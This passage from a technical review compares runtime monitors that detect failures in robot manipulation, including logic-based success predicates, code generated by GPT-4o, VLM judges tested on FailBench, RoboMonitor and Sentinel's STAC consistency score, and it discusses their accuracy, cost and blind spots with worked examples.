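|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper stays open | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Object slips | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Wrong compartment | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

The task vector helped most in detecting placements in the wrong compartment. In a further test, Zhou and colleagues added placements in the three wrong compartments to the training data as separate tasks, so the movements were familiar but still wrong for the instruction. RC-NF's results hardly changed with the task vector but fell to about 0.6 without it. FAIL-Detect's results fell to 0.5, which is chance level. The clearest measured benefit of the instruction is therefore that the monitor catches familiar movements that don't fit the current task.

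In these tests, the monitor had two advantages it wouldn't have on a real robot. The simulator gave it the exact position of each object in the first image, whereas a VLM could choose the wrong object or draw a poor bounding box. Zhou and colleagues also designed the anomalies themselves, so the comparison may favour the kind of movement their monitor tracks.

The gain also requires a good deal of task knowledge. RC-NF was trained on 50 demonstrations of each task and needs a separate threshold for each. Its task vectors don't encode what the instructions mean. Zhou and colleagues spread ten vectors evenly over a sphere and assigned one to each of the ten instructions, so the vector for "put the mug on the plate" is no closer to the one for "put the cup on the plate" than to the one for "turn on the stove". Adding an eleventh instruction requires a new vector and retraining the network. FAIL-Detect,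 FIPER and VLA-FAIL also need data from the task, and detectors of this type usually lose accuracy on tasks outside their data. RC-NF must also be given the current task and the objects that matter for it.

In return, RC-NF doesn't read the policy's internal features, so retraining the policy doesn't necessarily invalidate the monitor. It takes 87 milliseconds per image on a consumer graphics card, including 50 for SAM2. In demonstrations with the VLA π0, the robot paused when someone closed the drawer, and moved back towards its starting position when someone took the ball out of the gripper and put it on the table. Zhou and colleagues report no success rates for these responses, so the demonstrations show that the alarm can trigger a useful correction, but not how often it does.

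## Checks that test whether the task succeeded

RC-NF flags movements that are unusual for the current task, but an unusual movement may still finish the task. A success predicate, written or learned for one task, checks whether the robot reached the goal. The robot can use the result to stop, retry or move on. Developers often use the same result to label rollouts for training, so a bad predicate can harm both the current attempt and the next policy.

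### A predicate for inserting a peg

Suppose a robot has to push a peg into a hole 25 millimetres deep. An invented predicate might have four parts.

| Quantity | Requirement | Error it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways distance *x* between the centre lines of peg and hole | At most 0.5 mm | The peg is beside the hole |
| Depth *d* of the peg's tip | At least 24 mm | The peg rests on the rim or is stuck halfway |
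| Force *F* along the hole while the robot presses lightly | 3 to 15 newtons | The peg hangs above the bottom, or the robot is forcing it |
| Duration | 0.5 seconds without a break | The peg springs back out |

The insertion has succeeded at time *t* if, for every moment *s* from *t* − 0.5 to *t*,

*x*(*s*) ≤ 0.5 and *d*(*s*) ≥ 24 and 3 ≤ *F*(*s*) ≤ 15

Signal temporal logic, which Manganaris and colleagues describe in their survey, is a formal language for such conditions on measured quantities over time. It gives a true-or-false result and a robustness value, which is the margin by which the signal meets or violates the condition. When "and" joins several conditions, the overall robustness is the smallest of their robustness values.

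Suppose the designer treats 1 millimetre and 5 newtons each as one unit. With *x* at 0.3, *d* at 24.6 and *F* at 8, the margins are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, so the robustness is 0.2. If the peg then creeps back to 23.5 millimetres, the robustness falls to −0.5. Negated robustness could serve as a failure score, but only near the deadline, because the peg starts outside the hole even in successful insertions.

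### Wrong conditions and inadequate sensors

A predicate can be wrong because its condition doesn't capture the goal. If the robot inserts the wrong peg, or cracks the right one while inserting it, all four requirements may hold even though the task has failed.

A check can also use the right condition but rely on sensors that don't show whether it has been met. Many robots calculate the peg's depth from their joint angles and assume the peg hasn't moved in the gripper. Suppose a crumb of plastic stops the peg at 22 millimetres, and the gripper slides 3 millimetres further down the peg. The robot calculates a depth of 25 millimetres, measures the expected force because the peg is pressing on the crumb, and records a success.

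An engineer can tell these errors apart by measuring the finished work independently and checking the success condition against those measurements. If the condition accepts a bad insertion, it needs rewriting. If it rejects the insertion, the condition is sound and the robot needs a better measurement, such as one from a camera with a view of the peg's collar. Stricter tolerances would not catch the crumb, because the calculated depth was already perfect.

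### Conditions that apply during the task

Some requirements leave no trace in the final state. A robot that touches raw meat and then a clean bowl may finish with everything in the right place. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, therefore check whole rollouts with rules in linear temporal logic over finite traces, a language for sequences that end. One of the rules is

always (grasped → (stable until released))

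The formula means that whenever the robot holds an object, the grasp must stay stable until the robot lets go. Before the rollout, software translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with a few states. At each step, the automaton reads which of the three propositions are true and moves to its next state, so the monitor doesn't need to store the history. The table shows a robot that picks up a mug, puts it down and picks it up again, after which the mug tilts in the gripper.

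| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasped? | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stable? | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Released? | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Automaton | Idle | Waiting | Waiting | Idle | Waiting | Violated |

If this rollout had ended at step 5 with the robot still holding the mug, it would have broken the rule under the standard "until" operator, which requires the release to happen eventually. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a weak "until", which also accepts a grasp that stays stable to the end. Its rules don't require anything to happen eventually, so the monitor can report every violation at the step where it occurs.

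An ordinary automaton stays in the violated state for the rest of the rollout. Huang and colleagues add a recovery condition that resets it, which lets them count repeated violations and measure how long each lasts.

### Rules that an idle robot satisfies

A robot can avoid breaking a rule about grasping by never picking anything up. Peng and colleagues found that policies without fine-tuning looked safe in 78 to 83% of simulated rollouts, mostly because they did very little. They broke a rule in 30 to 54% of the rollouts where they touched a task object.

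Huang and colleagues deal with this by dividing violations by the number of occasions on which a rule applied. They tested seven policies on 50 simulated kitchen tasks, 40 tabletop tasks or both. Failed rollouts had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per occasion as successful ones, so task success is some evidence of safety. The clearest exception was plating and serving food, where successful rollouts had about 0.10 violations per occasion, compared with 0.06 for all rollouts. In those tasks, the policies seem to have reached the goal partly through unsafe contact.

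In ManiGuard, between 6% and 21% of successful rollouts broke a rule, depending on the policy. Peng and colleagues also used the monitor to select training data, keeping only demonstrations that completed the task without a violation. Fine-tuning on these demonstrations raised the share of rollouts that were both safe and successful from near zero to between 7.5% and 29.8%. Adding more such demonstrations did not close the remaining gap.

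The simulator supplied exact positions and contacts for both benchmarks. A real robot has to estimate whether a grasp is stable, and small errors add up over a rollout. If a collision sensor gave a false reading in 1% of steps, independently each time, the rule "never collide" would raise a false alarm in 87% of collision-free rollouts of 200 steps. Requiring three positive readings in a row would cut that to about 0.02%, but real sensor errors often come in clusters, so the improvement would be smaller. Huang and colleagues already use such short delays to filter out simulator noise, and they leave the effect of perception errors to future work. Peng and colleagues also applied their rules to a physical Franka arm and found only partial agreement with the simulation.

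### Programs generated from a task description

Engineers can write predicates like the one for the peg, but each new task takes more of their time. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Code-as-Monitor*, proposed that a VLM write the check instead. For the instruction to move a pan of bread to the stove without losing the bread, the method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o chooses the next subgoal and lists its constraints. During the move, the pan must stay level and the bread must stay in it. At the end, the pan must be above the stove.
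2. A segmentation model finds the relevant parts of each object and reduces them to points, lines and surfaces in three dimensions.
3. GPT-4o receives images with these elements marked and writes a short program that calculates distances and angles between them.
4. A tracking model follows the elements while the program runs. If a constraint fails, the robot stops, and GPT-4o receives the reason and makes a new plan.

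For example, the program might let the pan tilt by up to 15 degrees. Fan and colleagues had to switch off a general 15-degree limit for a task that required tilting a wine bottle. A generated limit avoids that problem because it applies only to the subgoal GPT-4o wrote it for.

Zhou and colleagues compared their method with DoReMi, which repeatedly asks a VLM about the robot's progress. The table covers three simulated tasks, and each success rate is from ten undisturbed runs.

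| Task | Success (DoReMi) | Success (Code-as-Monitor) | Time (DoReMi) | Time (Code-as-Monitor) | Tokens (DoReMi) | Tokens (Code-as-Monitor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a pen in a holder | 40% | 60% | 178 s | 102 s | 54,500 | 25,800 |
| Shelve a book | 50% | 70% | 127 s | 93 s | 38,700 | 18,700 |
| Pour tea | 0% | 50% | Not given | 175 s | Not given | 44,200 |

Code-as-Monitor used about half as many tokens, partly because GPT-4o writes the program only once per subgoal. Tokens are the units of text and image that a VLM processes, and providers usually charge by the token. Calculating the teapot's tilt also worked much better than asking a VLM to judge it from one image.

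With ten runs per cell, the differences for the pen and the book could easily be due to chance, though Code-as-Monitor also did better when the researchers disturbed the objects. More importantly, Zhou and colleagues don't report detection accuracy. They argue that accuracy doesn't apply to a program that runs continuously, but such a program can still raise false alarms and miss failures. Their success rates combine the effects of those errors with the quality of the new plans.

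Generated programs can have both faults of a hand-written predicate. GPT-4o may choose the wrong constraint, and the segmentation or tracking may lose the object. On the book task, success fell from 65% to 40% when the system used only the front camera, partly because objects hid one another and partly because GPT-4o mistook surfaces for lines. The segmentation model's outlines of object parts overlapped the correct ones by only about 60% on average. A newer model than GPT-4o would probably write better programs, but they would still depend on what the cameras capture.

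### False successes in simulation

A false success is a rollout that the robot's own check records as a success although the task failed. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, studied how well other detectors can find such rollouts afterwards. A simulated ALOHA robot with a scripted controller attempted two tasks, transferring a cube and inserting a peg. Bedi shifted and rotated the objects slightly and varied their friction so that some attempts would fail for physical reasons. The robot's check used only the robot's joint data, while the simulator supplied the true outcome.

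For each task, Bedi kept 500 rollouts that had passed the check, but 47.6% of the transfers and 31.8% of the insertions had actually failed. These rates don't show how common false successes are on real robots, because Bedi disturbed the scenes deliberately and chose a simple check.

Bedi then trained two detectors for each task, one using 39 statistics of joint speed and the other using only the position and visible area of the object in the final camera image. The results come from 150 held-out rollouts per task.

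| Task | Detector | False successes caught | True successes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Joint data | 97% | 97% |
| Transfer | Vision | 99% | 99% |
| Insertion | Joint data | 65% | 81% |
| Insertion | Vision | 94% | 99% |

For insertion, the percentages mean that the joint detector missed 17 of 48 false successes and wrongly rejected 19 of 102 true ones. The vision detector missed 3 false successes and wrongly rejected 1 true one.

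Bedi argues that the joint-data results are upper bounds, mainly because the simulator added no sensor noise. In the first 100 steps of the transfer task, one joint feature averaged 0.8598 in true successes and 0.8608 in false ones. The detector could use this difference because the simulated values hardly varied within each group, but ordinary noise in a real robot's sensors would hide it. The difference grew to about 4% in the next 100 steps, so noise might not hide the whole signal.

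The controller also helped the joint detector. It received the peg's true position and steered towards it, so the arm's path depended on how far Bedi had moved the peg, and that distance also affected the chance of success. A learned policy would produce different joint data. For the transfer task, Bedi adds that the failures changed the load on the arm, which makes them ordinary execution failures that a loose check had passed. That explanation is incomplete, because the joint data already differed in the first 100 steps, when the arm may not yet have lifted the cube.

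The vision results are probably optimistic too. The detector found the object by its colour in a clean simulated image, and it learned from labelled outcomes of the same task. Bedi ran each experiment with one random seed. The comparison still supports the modest conclusion that a robot checking an insertion by joint data alone will miss failures that a camera can reveal.

### VLMs as judges

A vision-language model (VLM) judge takes the task instruction and a recording and outputs whether the robot succeeded. It needs no outcome labels from the task. Developers use its outputs as training rewards and to filter data, rank policies and trigger retries. Agia describes Sentinel, which uses a VLM judge during the task to assess from video whether the robot is making progress.

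*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 VLM-based detectors on 2,197 finished attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally, whereas many earlier benchmarks staged failures or edited recordings to create them. The table gives balanced accuracy for the five detectors already fine-tuned to recognise failures and for four of the six general models. The last column shows how each fine-tuned detector's base model performed.

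| Detector | Type | Average over sources | Contact-rich assembly | Original model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.60 | |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | General | 0.75 | 0.58 | |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.54 | |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | General | 0.53 | 0.51 | |
| Guardian | Fine-tuned | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| RoboReward-8B | Fine-tuned | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| ViFailback-8B | Fine-tuned | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
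| RoboFAC-7B | Fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Fine-tuned | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Every fine-tuned detector scored below every general model except the smallest, Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking. None outscored the model it was fine-tuned from, although Guardian and FailSense practically matched theirs. Guardian scored higher than its original model on the two sources from its own developers but lower on the other eleven (0.60 against 0.64). Fine-tuning seems to have made these models better at recognising failures in one collection of recordings and worse at recognising them in others.

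Published accuracy figures had hidden some of this. RoboFAC's reported accuracy was 80.6%, on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. A detector that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well. In FailBench, RoboFAC labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes from that source as failures.

The general models' accuracy also varied widely between sources. Gemma scored 0.95 on one set of tabletop tasks and 0.58 on assembly. GPT-4o averaged 0.69, while an earlier project, WorldGym, had measured 0.89 for it on recordings from a single dataset. So although a VLM judge can run without labelled examples, its users need some from their own robot and task to measure how accurate it is.

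### Contact and the bias towards success

Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the differences to what the judge has to see. The models often caught failures in which the robot moved the wrong object, but missed ones in which a gripper closed on nothing or a part stopped just short of its place. The researchers acknowledge that they based this explanation on an informal inspection of errors. The pattern may not always hold, since in the tests of RC-NF, GPT-5 performed at chance level when the robot took a book to the wrong compartment.

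The assembly result is clearer. Even the best detector had a balanced accuracy of only 0.60 over 124 attempts, with a margin of error of about 0.09, so it was barely distinguishable from guessing. Some later runs with different settings reached 0.61 to 0.65, which isn't much better. These recordings show tasks like the peg insertion, where a millimetre of depth may occupy only a few pixels. Four of FailBench's sources recorded force or sound, but the tests used only images and instructions. A force reading might settle some of the cases that are unclear from the images.

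When the images were ambiguous, Gemma tended to answer that the robot had succeeded. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl is empty in every later frame, but Gemma's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. Gemma's reasoning was longer before wrong answers (1,868 characters on average) than before right ones (1,464), though this may be because harder recordings call for more reasoning.

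The evidence for this bias comes mainly from Gemma, because the researchers could read its reasoning. Not every detector shares the bias, as RoboFAC and ViFailback answered "failure" almost regardless of the recording. For a runtime monitor, a bias towards success is usually worse than a bias towards failure, because the robot moves on to the next step after a failure the monitor missed.

Cropping the images improved accuracy slightly. A VLM received four frames without the outcome and drew a box around the area that would show whether the task had succeeded. Gemini 3 Flash then judged the cropped recording. Its average accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797, with 223 corrected answers and 160 new errors. The largest gain, almost 11 points, was on simulated scenes in which the important object was small. Accuracy fell on three sources that contained both successes and failures, and on assembly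 it rose only from 0.57 to 0.59. A majority vote among three strong models did no better on assembly and tripled the cost.

Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, so the best models of late 2026 may well score higher. FailBench also covers only finished attempts by arms with two-fingered grippers, and its labeling rules differ between data sources. For example, in one source any abnormal event during an attempt makes it a failure, while in others only the result matters. Some apparent errors may therefore come from different definitions of success.

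### A monitor trained on phases, failures and completion

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from the tasks it monitors. It takes the instruction and eight recent sets of camera images, and outputs the current phase, such as "pick" or "place", the probability of a failure and the probability that the task is complete. The robot's control program can use these outputs to decide whether to continue, start a recovery routine or begin the next step.

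Training has two stages. In the first, the vision part of the monitor learns from 25 hours of unlabelled recordings, covering 12 tasks and two types of robot. It learns to predict how the scene will look after a given series of commands, to infer the commands from the change in the scene, and to fill in hidden parts of an image. In the second, the monitor learns from rollouts in which people labelled the phases, failures and completion over time. Ajith and colleagues compared 52 labelled rollouts, 13 for each of four tasks, with a larger set of 100.

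The test used 66 other rollouts of the same four tasks. Average precision is a measure much like AUCPR, and 100% is perfect.

| Monitor | Labelled rollouts | Correct phase | Completion, average precision | Failure, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMonitor | 52 | 93% | 88% | 46% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 52 | 89% | 85% | 59% |
| RoboMonitor | 100 | 94% | 92% | 72% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 100 | 92% | 91% | 68% |
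| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | A few examples in the prompt | 75% | 64% | 33% |

With 52 labelled rollouts, RoboMonitor recognised phases well but was worse at detecting failures than Robometer, a model already trained on failed attempts. Doubling the labels barely changed RoboMonitor's phase accuracy but raised its failure score by 26 points. Phases occur in every rollout, whereas failures are rare and vary more, so a small set of labels contains few of them.

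In the study by Ajith and colleagues, the fine-tuned monitors easily beat the general Gemini model, while in FailBench most general models beat the fine-tuned ones. The results are compatible because the first study trained and tested its monitors on the same four tasks. Training on labels from a task seems to help a monitor on that task, but neither study shows that it helps on other tasks.

Ajith and colleagues also ran the monitor live. In 40 trials in which a real two-armed robot packed reels, the monitor caught 15 of 18 failures. The robot recovered from 13 of those 15 and finished 35 trials. In 40 simulated trials of sorting tools, the monitor caught 11 of 12 failures, and the robot recovered from all 11 and finished 39 trials. No false alarm set off a recovery in either set of trials.

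The five unfinished packing trials match the three missed failures and two unsuccessful recoveries. Without the monitor, the robot would have finished an estimated 22 trials, assuming that every failure would have ended its trial and that no trial had more than one. The experiment did not test this condition. The monitor raised no false alarms in 40 trials, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-alarm rate as high as about 7% per trial.

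### General machinery, specific questions

The same VLM judge can assess the peg, the mug and the pan without retraining, but it must be given the task each time. A scripted predicate needs new code for each task.

| Check | Work for a new task | Computation at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted predicate | Write the conditions, set the tolerances and perhaps add a sensor | A few comparisons per step, plus any image processing |
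| Code-as-Monitor | Write an instruction | 19,000 to 44,000 tokens per run in the three simulated tasks, plus tracking |
| RoboMonitor | Label about 13 to 27 rollouts over time | 180 to 200 milliseconds per answer on a workstation graphics card |
| Repeated VLM questions (DoReMi) | Write an instruction | 39,000 to 55,000 tokens per run in two of those tasks |

The scripted peg predicate uses arithmetic similar to that in Gupta's movement checks, which took about 13 microseconds per step. One answer from RoboMonitor takes roughly 15,000 times as long, though the hardware differs. The peg predicate loses much of this speed advantage if it needs a camera to locate the peg, because the vision model then does most of the computing.

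The instruction "insert the peg" also omits the depth, force and holding time that an engineer would have to specify. A developer can add "at least 24 millimetres deep, for half a second" to the question, but then has to do much of the work of writing the predicate, and the VLM may still be unable to distinguish 22 millimetres from 24. A scripted predicate with a force sensor is probably worth the effort in a factory that inserts the same peg thousands of times a day. A home robot that receives new instructions all day can't wait for an engineer each time, so it will probably need a VLM judge or generated code, and its designers should expect missed failures wherever success depends on contact.

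## What each kind of check misses, and how the two are combined

Suppose a red mug and a blue mug stand on a table, and a robot smoothly moves the red one to the shelf. The rollout succeeded if the instruction was "put the red mug on the shelf" and failed if it was "put the blue mug on the shelf", even though the joint positions, forces and camera images are identical in both cases. A monitor that receives only those signals must give both rollouts the same score, so at any threshold it misclassifies one of them.

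This is the main argument for checking whether a robot achieves its goal, as well as how it moves. It is valid, but it applies to fewer monitors than it seems to.

### When a monitor's inputs contain the goal

The argument assumes that a score depends only on the monitor's inputs, which is hard to dispute. Adding randomness to the score wouldn't help separate the two rollouts. The argument also assumes that the inputs don't include the goal, which is less often true.

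When a novelty detector is trained only on successful red-mug rollouts, its training data implicitly defines the goal. If the robot takes the blue mug, the images look unfamiliar and the score rises. Once the robot has learned both tasks, both movements are familiar, so the score no longer separates the right mug from the wrong one. Zhou and colleagues created this situation by adding misplaced books to the training data as separate tasks, and FAIL-Detect, which received no instruction, fell to chance level.

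The argument also doesn't apply to monitors that read a policy's internal features, because the instruction influences those features. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes one such monitor, which uses linear formulas to estimate the robot's progress on the task from the features of the VLA π0.5. It raises an alarm when that progress departs from what successful demonstrations predict. The monitor needs no failure data and matched or beat SAFE and Robometer, so the features evidently contain useful information about progress.

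However, the features may also contain the policy's misreading of the instruction. If a VLA encodes "blue mug" and "red mug" almost identically, its features will resemble those of a successful red-mug rollout, and the probe may indicate good progress when the robot is doing the wrong task.

*LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) gives two examples of policies that continued regardless of what had happened. One missed a black bowl and carried its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate. Another, told to open a drawer, made a placing motion near a plate. This behaviour doesn't show whether the policy's features contained evidence of the mistake. The image encoder may have encoded the empty gripper even though the part that generates actions didn't use that information, and a monitor could then still detect the mistake from the features.

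Finally, the argument applies fully only when the policy is confidently wrong. A policy that is unsure which mug to take may hesitate between them, and a consistency check could detect that hesitation.

### How often the goal matters

Logic alone can't show how many of a robot's failures look exactly like successes. With no false alarms, a monitor that isn't given the goal could still catch 98% of failures if 2% look like successes, but at most 70% if 30% do.

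*I-FailSense* (2025) distinguishes control errors, such as an incomplete grasp, from mismatches between the instruction and the robot's behaviour. An earlier list of seven failure types has six control errors and only one mismatch, the wrong target object. But these counts don't show how often each type occurs, and *I-FailSense* argues that mismatches go well beyond wrong objects. The share of failures that are mismatches probably depends on the job, since a robot that inserts the same peg all day has few instructions to misread, while a home robot may receive a new one every few minutes.

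### What an end-of-task check misses

A success predicate that checks whether the mug is upright on the shelf will accept a rollout in which the arm knocked over a glass on the way. An engineer can add a condition for the glass, but would then need others for the plate, the lamp and anything else within reach. The final scene can also look normal after an injury, for example if the arm hits someone's hand and the person pulls it away. Even a predicate that covers the glass gives its result only at the end of the rollout, too late to stop the arm from knocking the glass over.

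Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, ran into the first of these problems while developing Sentinel. In one of their simulated tasks, two robots close a box with three lids, and a policy can close the box but damage the lids. Before setting the threshold, the researchers removed successes with unacceptable behaviour by hand, because otherwise the monitor would treat such behaviour as normal. But their test labels record only whether the policy completed the task, so an alarm about a damaged lid on a closed box would have counted as a false alarm.

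### Five hard cases

The table gives the result to expect from four kinds of check. These are expectations based on how the checks work, not measurements.

| Case | Correct result | Movement and force | Novelty and consistency | Success predicate at the end | VLM judge during the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joint jams | Alarm | Alarm almost at once | Alarm if the arm reaches an unfamiliar position | Failure, at the time limit | Alarm once the lack of progress is visible |
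| The gripper misses the mug and makes the usual movement empty | Alarm | No alarm, unless it measures grip width or load | Alarm only if the missing mug changes the image features enough | Failure, if it locates the mug itself | Alarm, if the camera shows the empty gripper |
| The robot holds two parts still for 30 seconds while glue sets | No alarm | False alarm from a stall detector | No alarm, if earlier successes included the wait | Success | No alarm, if the task description mentions the wait |
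| The robot confidently takes the red mug instead of the blue one | Alarm | No alarm | Usually no alarm, if both movements are familiar | Failure, if it checks the colour | Usually an alarm |
| The mug reaches the shelf, but the arm passes close to someone's face | Alarm | Alarm only if it measures distance or the arm is too fast | Alarm only if the path is unfamiliar | Success | Alarm only if the question covers danger and the timing is right |

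Simple checks are well suited to a jammed joint, because a torque residual can detect it in milliseconds without a description of the task. Knowledge of the goal can prevent false alarms as well as missed failures, since an arm waiting for glue to set produces the same joint data as one that is stuck. The empty gripper illustrates Gupta's remark that wrong actions can look physically valid.

Even a check that is given the goal catches some of these failures more often than others. In *Guardian* (2025), a VLM fine-tuned to recognise failures caught 96% of failures in which the robot made no progress, 86% of those in which the gripper didn't close and 85% of those involving the wrong object. It caught only 61% of those in which the robot handled the right object but left it in the wrong state or place. The model's developers measured these rates themselves, and in FailBench even the best VLM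 judge performed close to chance on contact-rich assembly.

None of the four checks reliably detects when the arm is near someone's face. The robot also needs to measure its distance to people separately and limit its speed based on that distance.

### Sentinel's consistency score

Sentinel runs a consistency check and a VLM judge in parallel. Agia and colleagues divide failures into two groups. In erratic failures, the policy keeps changing its plan, which can cause collisions, so the monitor must react quickly. In task progression failures, the policy consistently does something that won't complete the task, such as stalling or putting an object in the wrong place. A slower check is usually enough to catch these.

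The consistency check is STAC, short for statistical measures of temporal action consistency. At each prediction, the policy samples a batch of 32 or 256 action chunks of 16 actions each, and the robot executes the first 4 or 8 actions of one of them. STAC then compares the old and new batches over the moments that both cover. One of its distance measures is the maximum mean discrepancy:

*D* = (average similarity within the old batch) + (average similarity within the new batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches)

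The similarity of two sampled movements is exp(−*d*²/*β*), where *d* is the distance between them and *β* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical movements have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity close to 0.

Suppose the robot can pass a vase on the left or the right. If two movements have a similarity of 1 when they pass on the same side and 0 when they pass on opposite sides, the distances are as follows.

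| Old batch | New batch | *D* |
|---|---|---|
| All left | All left | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 |
| Half left, half right | All left | 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 |
| All left | All right | 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 |

The score doesn't rise while the policy keeps both options open. Committing to one side raises it once, by 0.5. A policy that switches sides at five successive predictions adds 2 each time, or 10 in total.

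The failure score is the sum of all distances since the start of the rollout. Agia and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the final sums in successful rollouts, using 50 rollouts for each simulated task and 10 for the real one. Because a distance is never negative, the sum never falls, so a rollout that ends below the threshold can't have crossed it earlier. A threshold based only on final sums can therefore control false alarms over the whole rollout, provided that new successes resemble the old ones. When they calculated the threshold from the demonstrations used to train the policy instead of the policy's own rollouts, false alarms rose significantly.

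Because the sum grows over time, the episode-length confound may inflate STAC's results. But the confound can't explain all of STAC's accuracy, because a baseline that summed the variance of the sampled actions caught only 26% of failures on a box-closing test in which STAC caught 99%. STAC also depends on how often the policy makes a new prediction. When the robot had to push a T-shaped block, STAC caught 95% of failures if the robot executed 8 actions per chunk but 61% if it executed 2, because little changes between predictions made so close together.

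STAC's advantage over novelty detection was clearest when the researchers changed the size of the box. The policy still succeeded in 41% of these rollouts. Three detectors based on image or point-cloud features flagged all of those successes, while STAC flagged 7% of them.

### Sentinel's progress check

The VLM receives a video of the rollout so far, at about one frame per second, along with the task description, elapsed time and time limit. It is prompted to write questions about the movement of the robot and relevant objects, answer them, compare progress with the time left, and conclude with "ok" or "failure". Sentinel queries the VLM twice per rollout.

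The description takes some care to write. For a robot pushing a chair under a table, it specifies a relatively straight path, no rotation to either side, and a seat that ends up properly under the table.

The video is essential. Given only the latest image, GPT-4o judged every successful box-closing rollout a failure, because it couldn't tell from one image whether the lids had moved. With video, it accepted 91% of them.

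The choice of model mattered just as much. On the box task, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 9% of successes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 65%. On another simulated task, in which two robots cover an object with a cloth, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 95% and Claude 16%. Agia and colleagues used GPT-4o for the box and Claude for the cloth, with a majority vote over three prompts. The reported results are therefore somewhat optimistic for a new task, where nobody yet knows which model works.

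### What the combination caught

Sentinel raises an alarm when either check does. The first row of the table covers box sizes that mostly caused erratic failures, and the next two cover changes that mostly caused task progression failures. The chair test used a real robot and included ten failures and ten successes.

| Test | Failures caught (STAC) | Failures caught (VLM) | Failures caught (Sentinel) | False alarms (STAC) | False alarms (VLM) | False alarms (Sentinel) |
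|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box, erratic | 99% | 77% | 100% | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| Box, progression | 65% | 88% | 96% | 3% | 11% | 14% |
| Cloth, progression | 12% | 85% | 88% | 7% | 7% | 11% |
| Chair | 80% | 90% | 100% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

In each test, Sentinel caught only 1 to 10 percentage points more failures than the better of its two parts. Its main benefit is that a team doesn't have to know in advance which part will be better. STAC alone caught 12% to 99% of failures, depending on the test, so a team that relied on it after the box test would have missed most of the failures with the cloth. In those failures, the policy usually let go of the cloth before reaching the object, without changing its plan.

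In the cloth test, the object was in an unfamiliar position, which a novelty detector might have flagged without being given the goal. The result therefore doesn't show that every monitor without the goal would miss 88% of these failures. The tests also show how often failures are consistent, but they don't measure how often a robot misreads an instruction, because each policy performed only one task.

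Agia repeats these results in the 2026 dissertation and notes that the two categories may not cover everything. Both consist of rollouts in which the robot doesn't complete its task, so they leave out, for example, rollouts in which it succeeds in a dangerous way.

STAC alone did much worse in later tests. In simulation, Liu and colleagues measured balanced accuracies of 0.58 with π0, 0.55 with π0.5 and 0.51 with a third policy, Fast-WAM. On three real tasks with π0.5, they measured 0.55, 0.61 and 0.72. They were comparing STAC with their own monitor and didn't test it together with a VLM judge. Still, STAC's accuracy with small, single-task diffusion policies doesn't seem to carry over to larger models.

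### Running cost

Liu and colleagues found that running π0.5 with STAC took 224 milliseconds per evaluation on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 67 milliseconds for the policy alone. Agia and colleagues describe STAC's overhead as negligible, which may be fair for their smaller policies but not for a VLA.

GPT-4o took 14.0 seconds on average to answer, while a whole rollout of the cloth task lasts at most 13 seconds. On the box task, which has a limit of 24 seconds, GPT-4o's alarms came at about 21 seconds on average. The researchers ran the monitors on recorded rollouts, and the alarm times seem to exclude the wait for an answer. If so, most of the VLM's alarms on a live robot would arrive after the rollout had ended. Newer models may answer faster, and Sentinel could query the VLM earlier, but the progress check as tested works more like an end-of-task check than a way to interrupt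 the robot.

### Requiring both alarms or accepting either

Suppose one monitor catches 80% of failures and another catches 70%, each interrupts 10% of successful runs, and their errors are independent. If the robot responds only when both raise an alarm, it catches 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of failures and interrupts 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of successful runs. If it responds when either raises an alarm, it misses only the failures that both miss, so it catches 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 94% of failures and interrupts 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of successful runs.

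| Rule | Failures caught | Successes interrupted | Balanced accuracy | Share of alarms that are genuine if 5% of attempts fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 80% | 10% | 0.85 | 30% |
| Second monitor alone | 70% | 10% | 0.80 | 27% |
| Both | 56% | 1% | 0.78 | 75% |
| Either | 94% | 19% | 0.88 | 21% |

Accepting an alarm from either check gives higher balanced accuracy than requiring both, but it produces four false alarms for every genuine one. Someone who has to walk over to the robot for every alarm would probably prefer to require both.

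Requiring both alarms is also slower than accepting either, because the monitor has to wait for the second alarm. In Sentinel, this would remove the advantage of the fast check, STAC, because each of its alarms would have to wait for the VLM. Requiring both would also have caught only about 9% of the cloth failures. Agia and colleagues give two further reasons for accepting either alarm. They had no failure data with which to weight the checks, and a simple rule makes it easy to see which check caused an alarm.

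### What correlation changes

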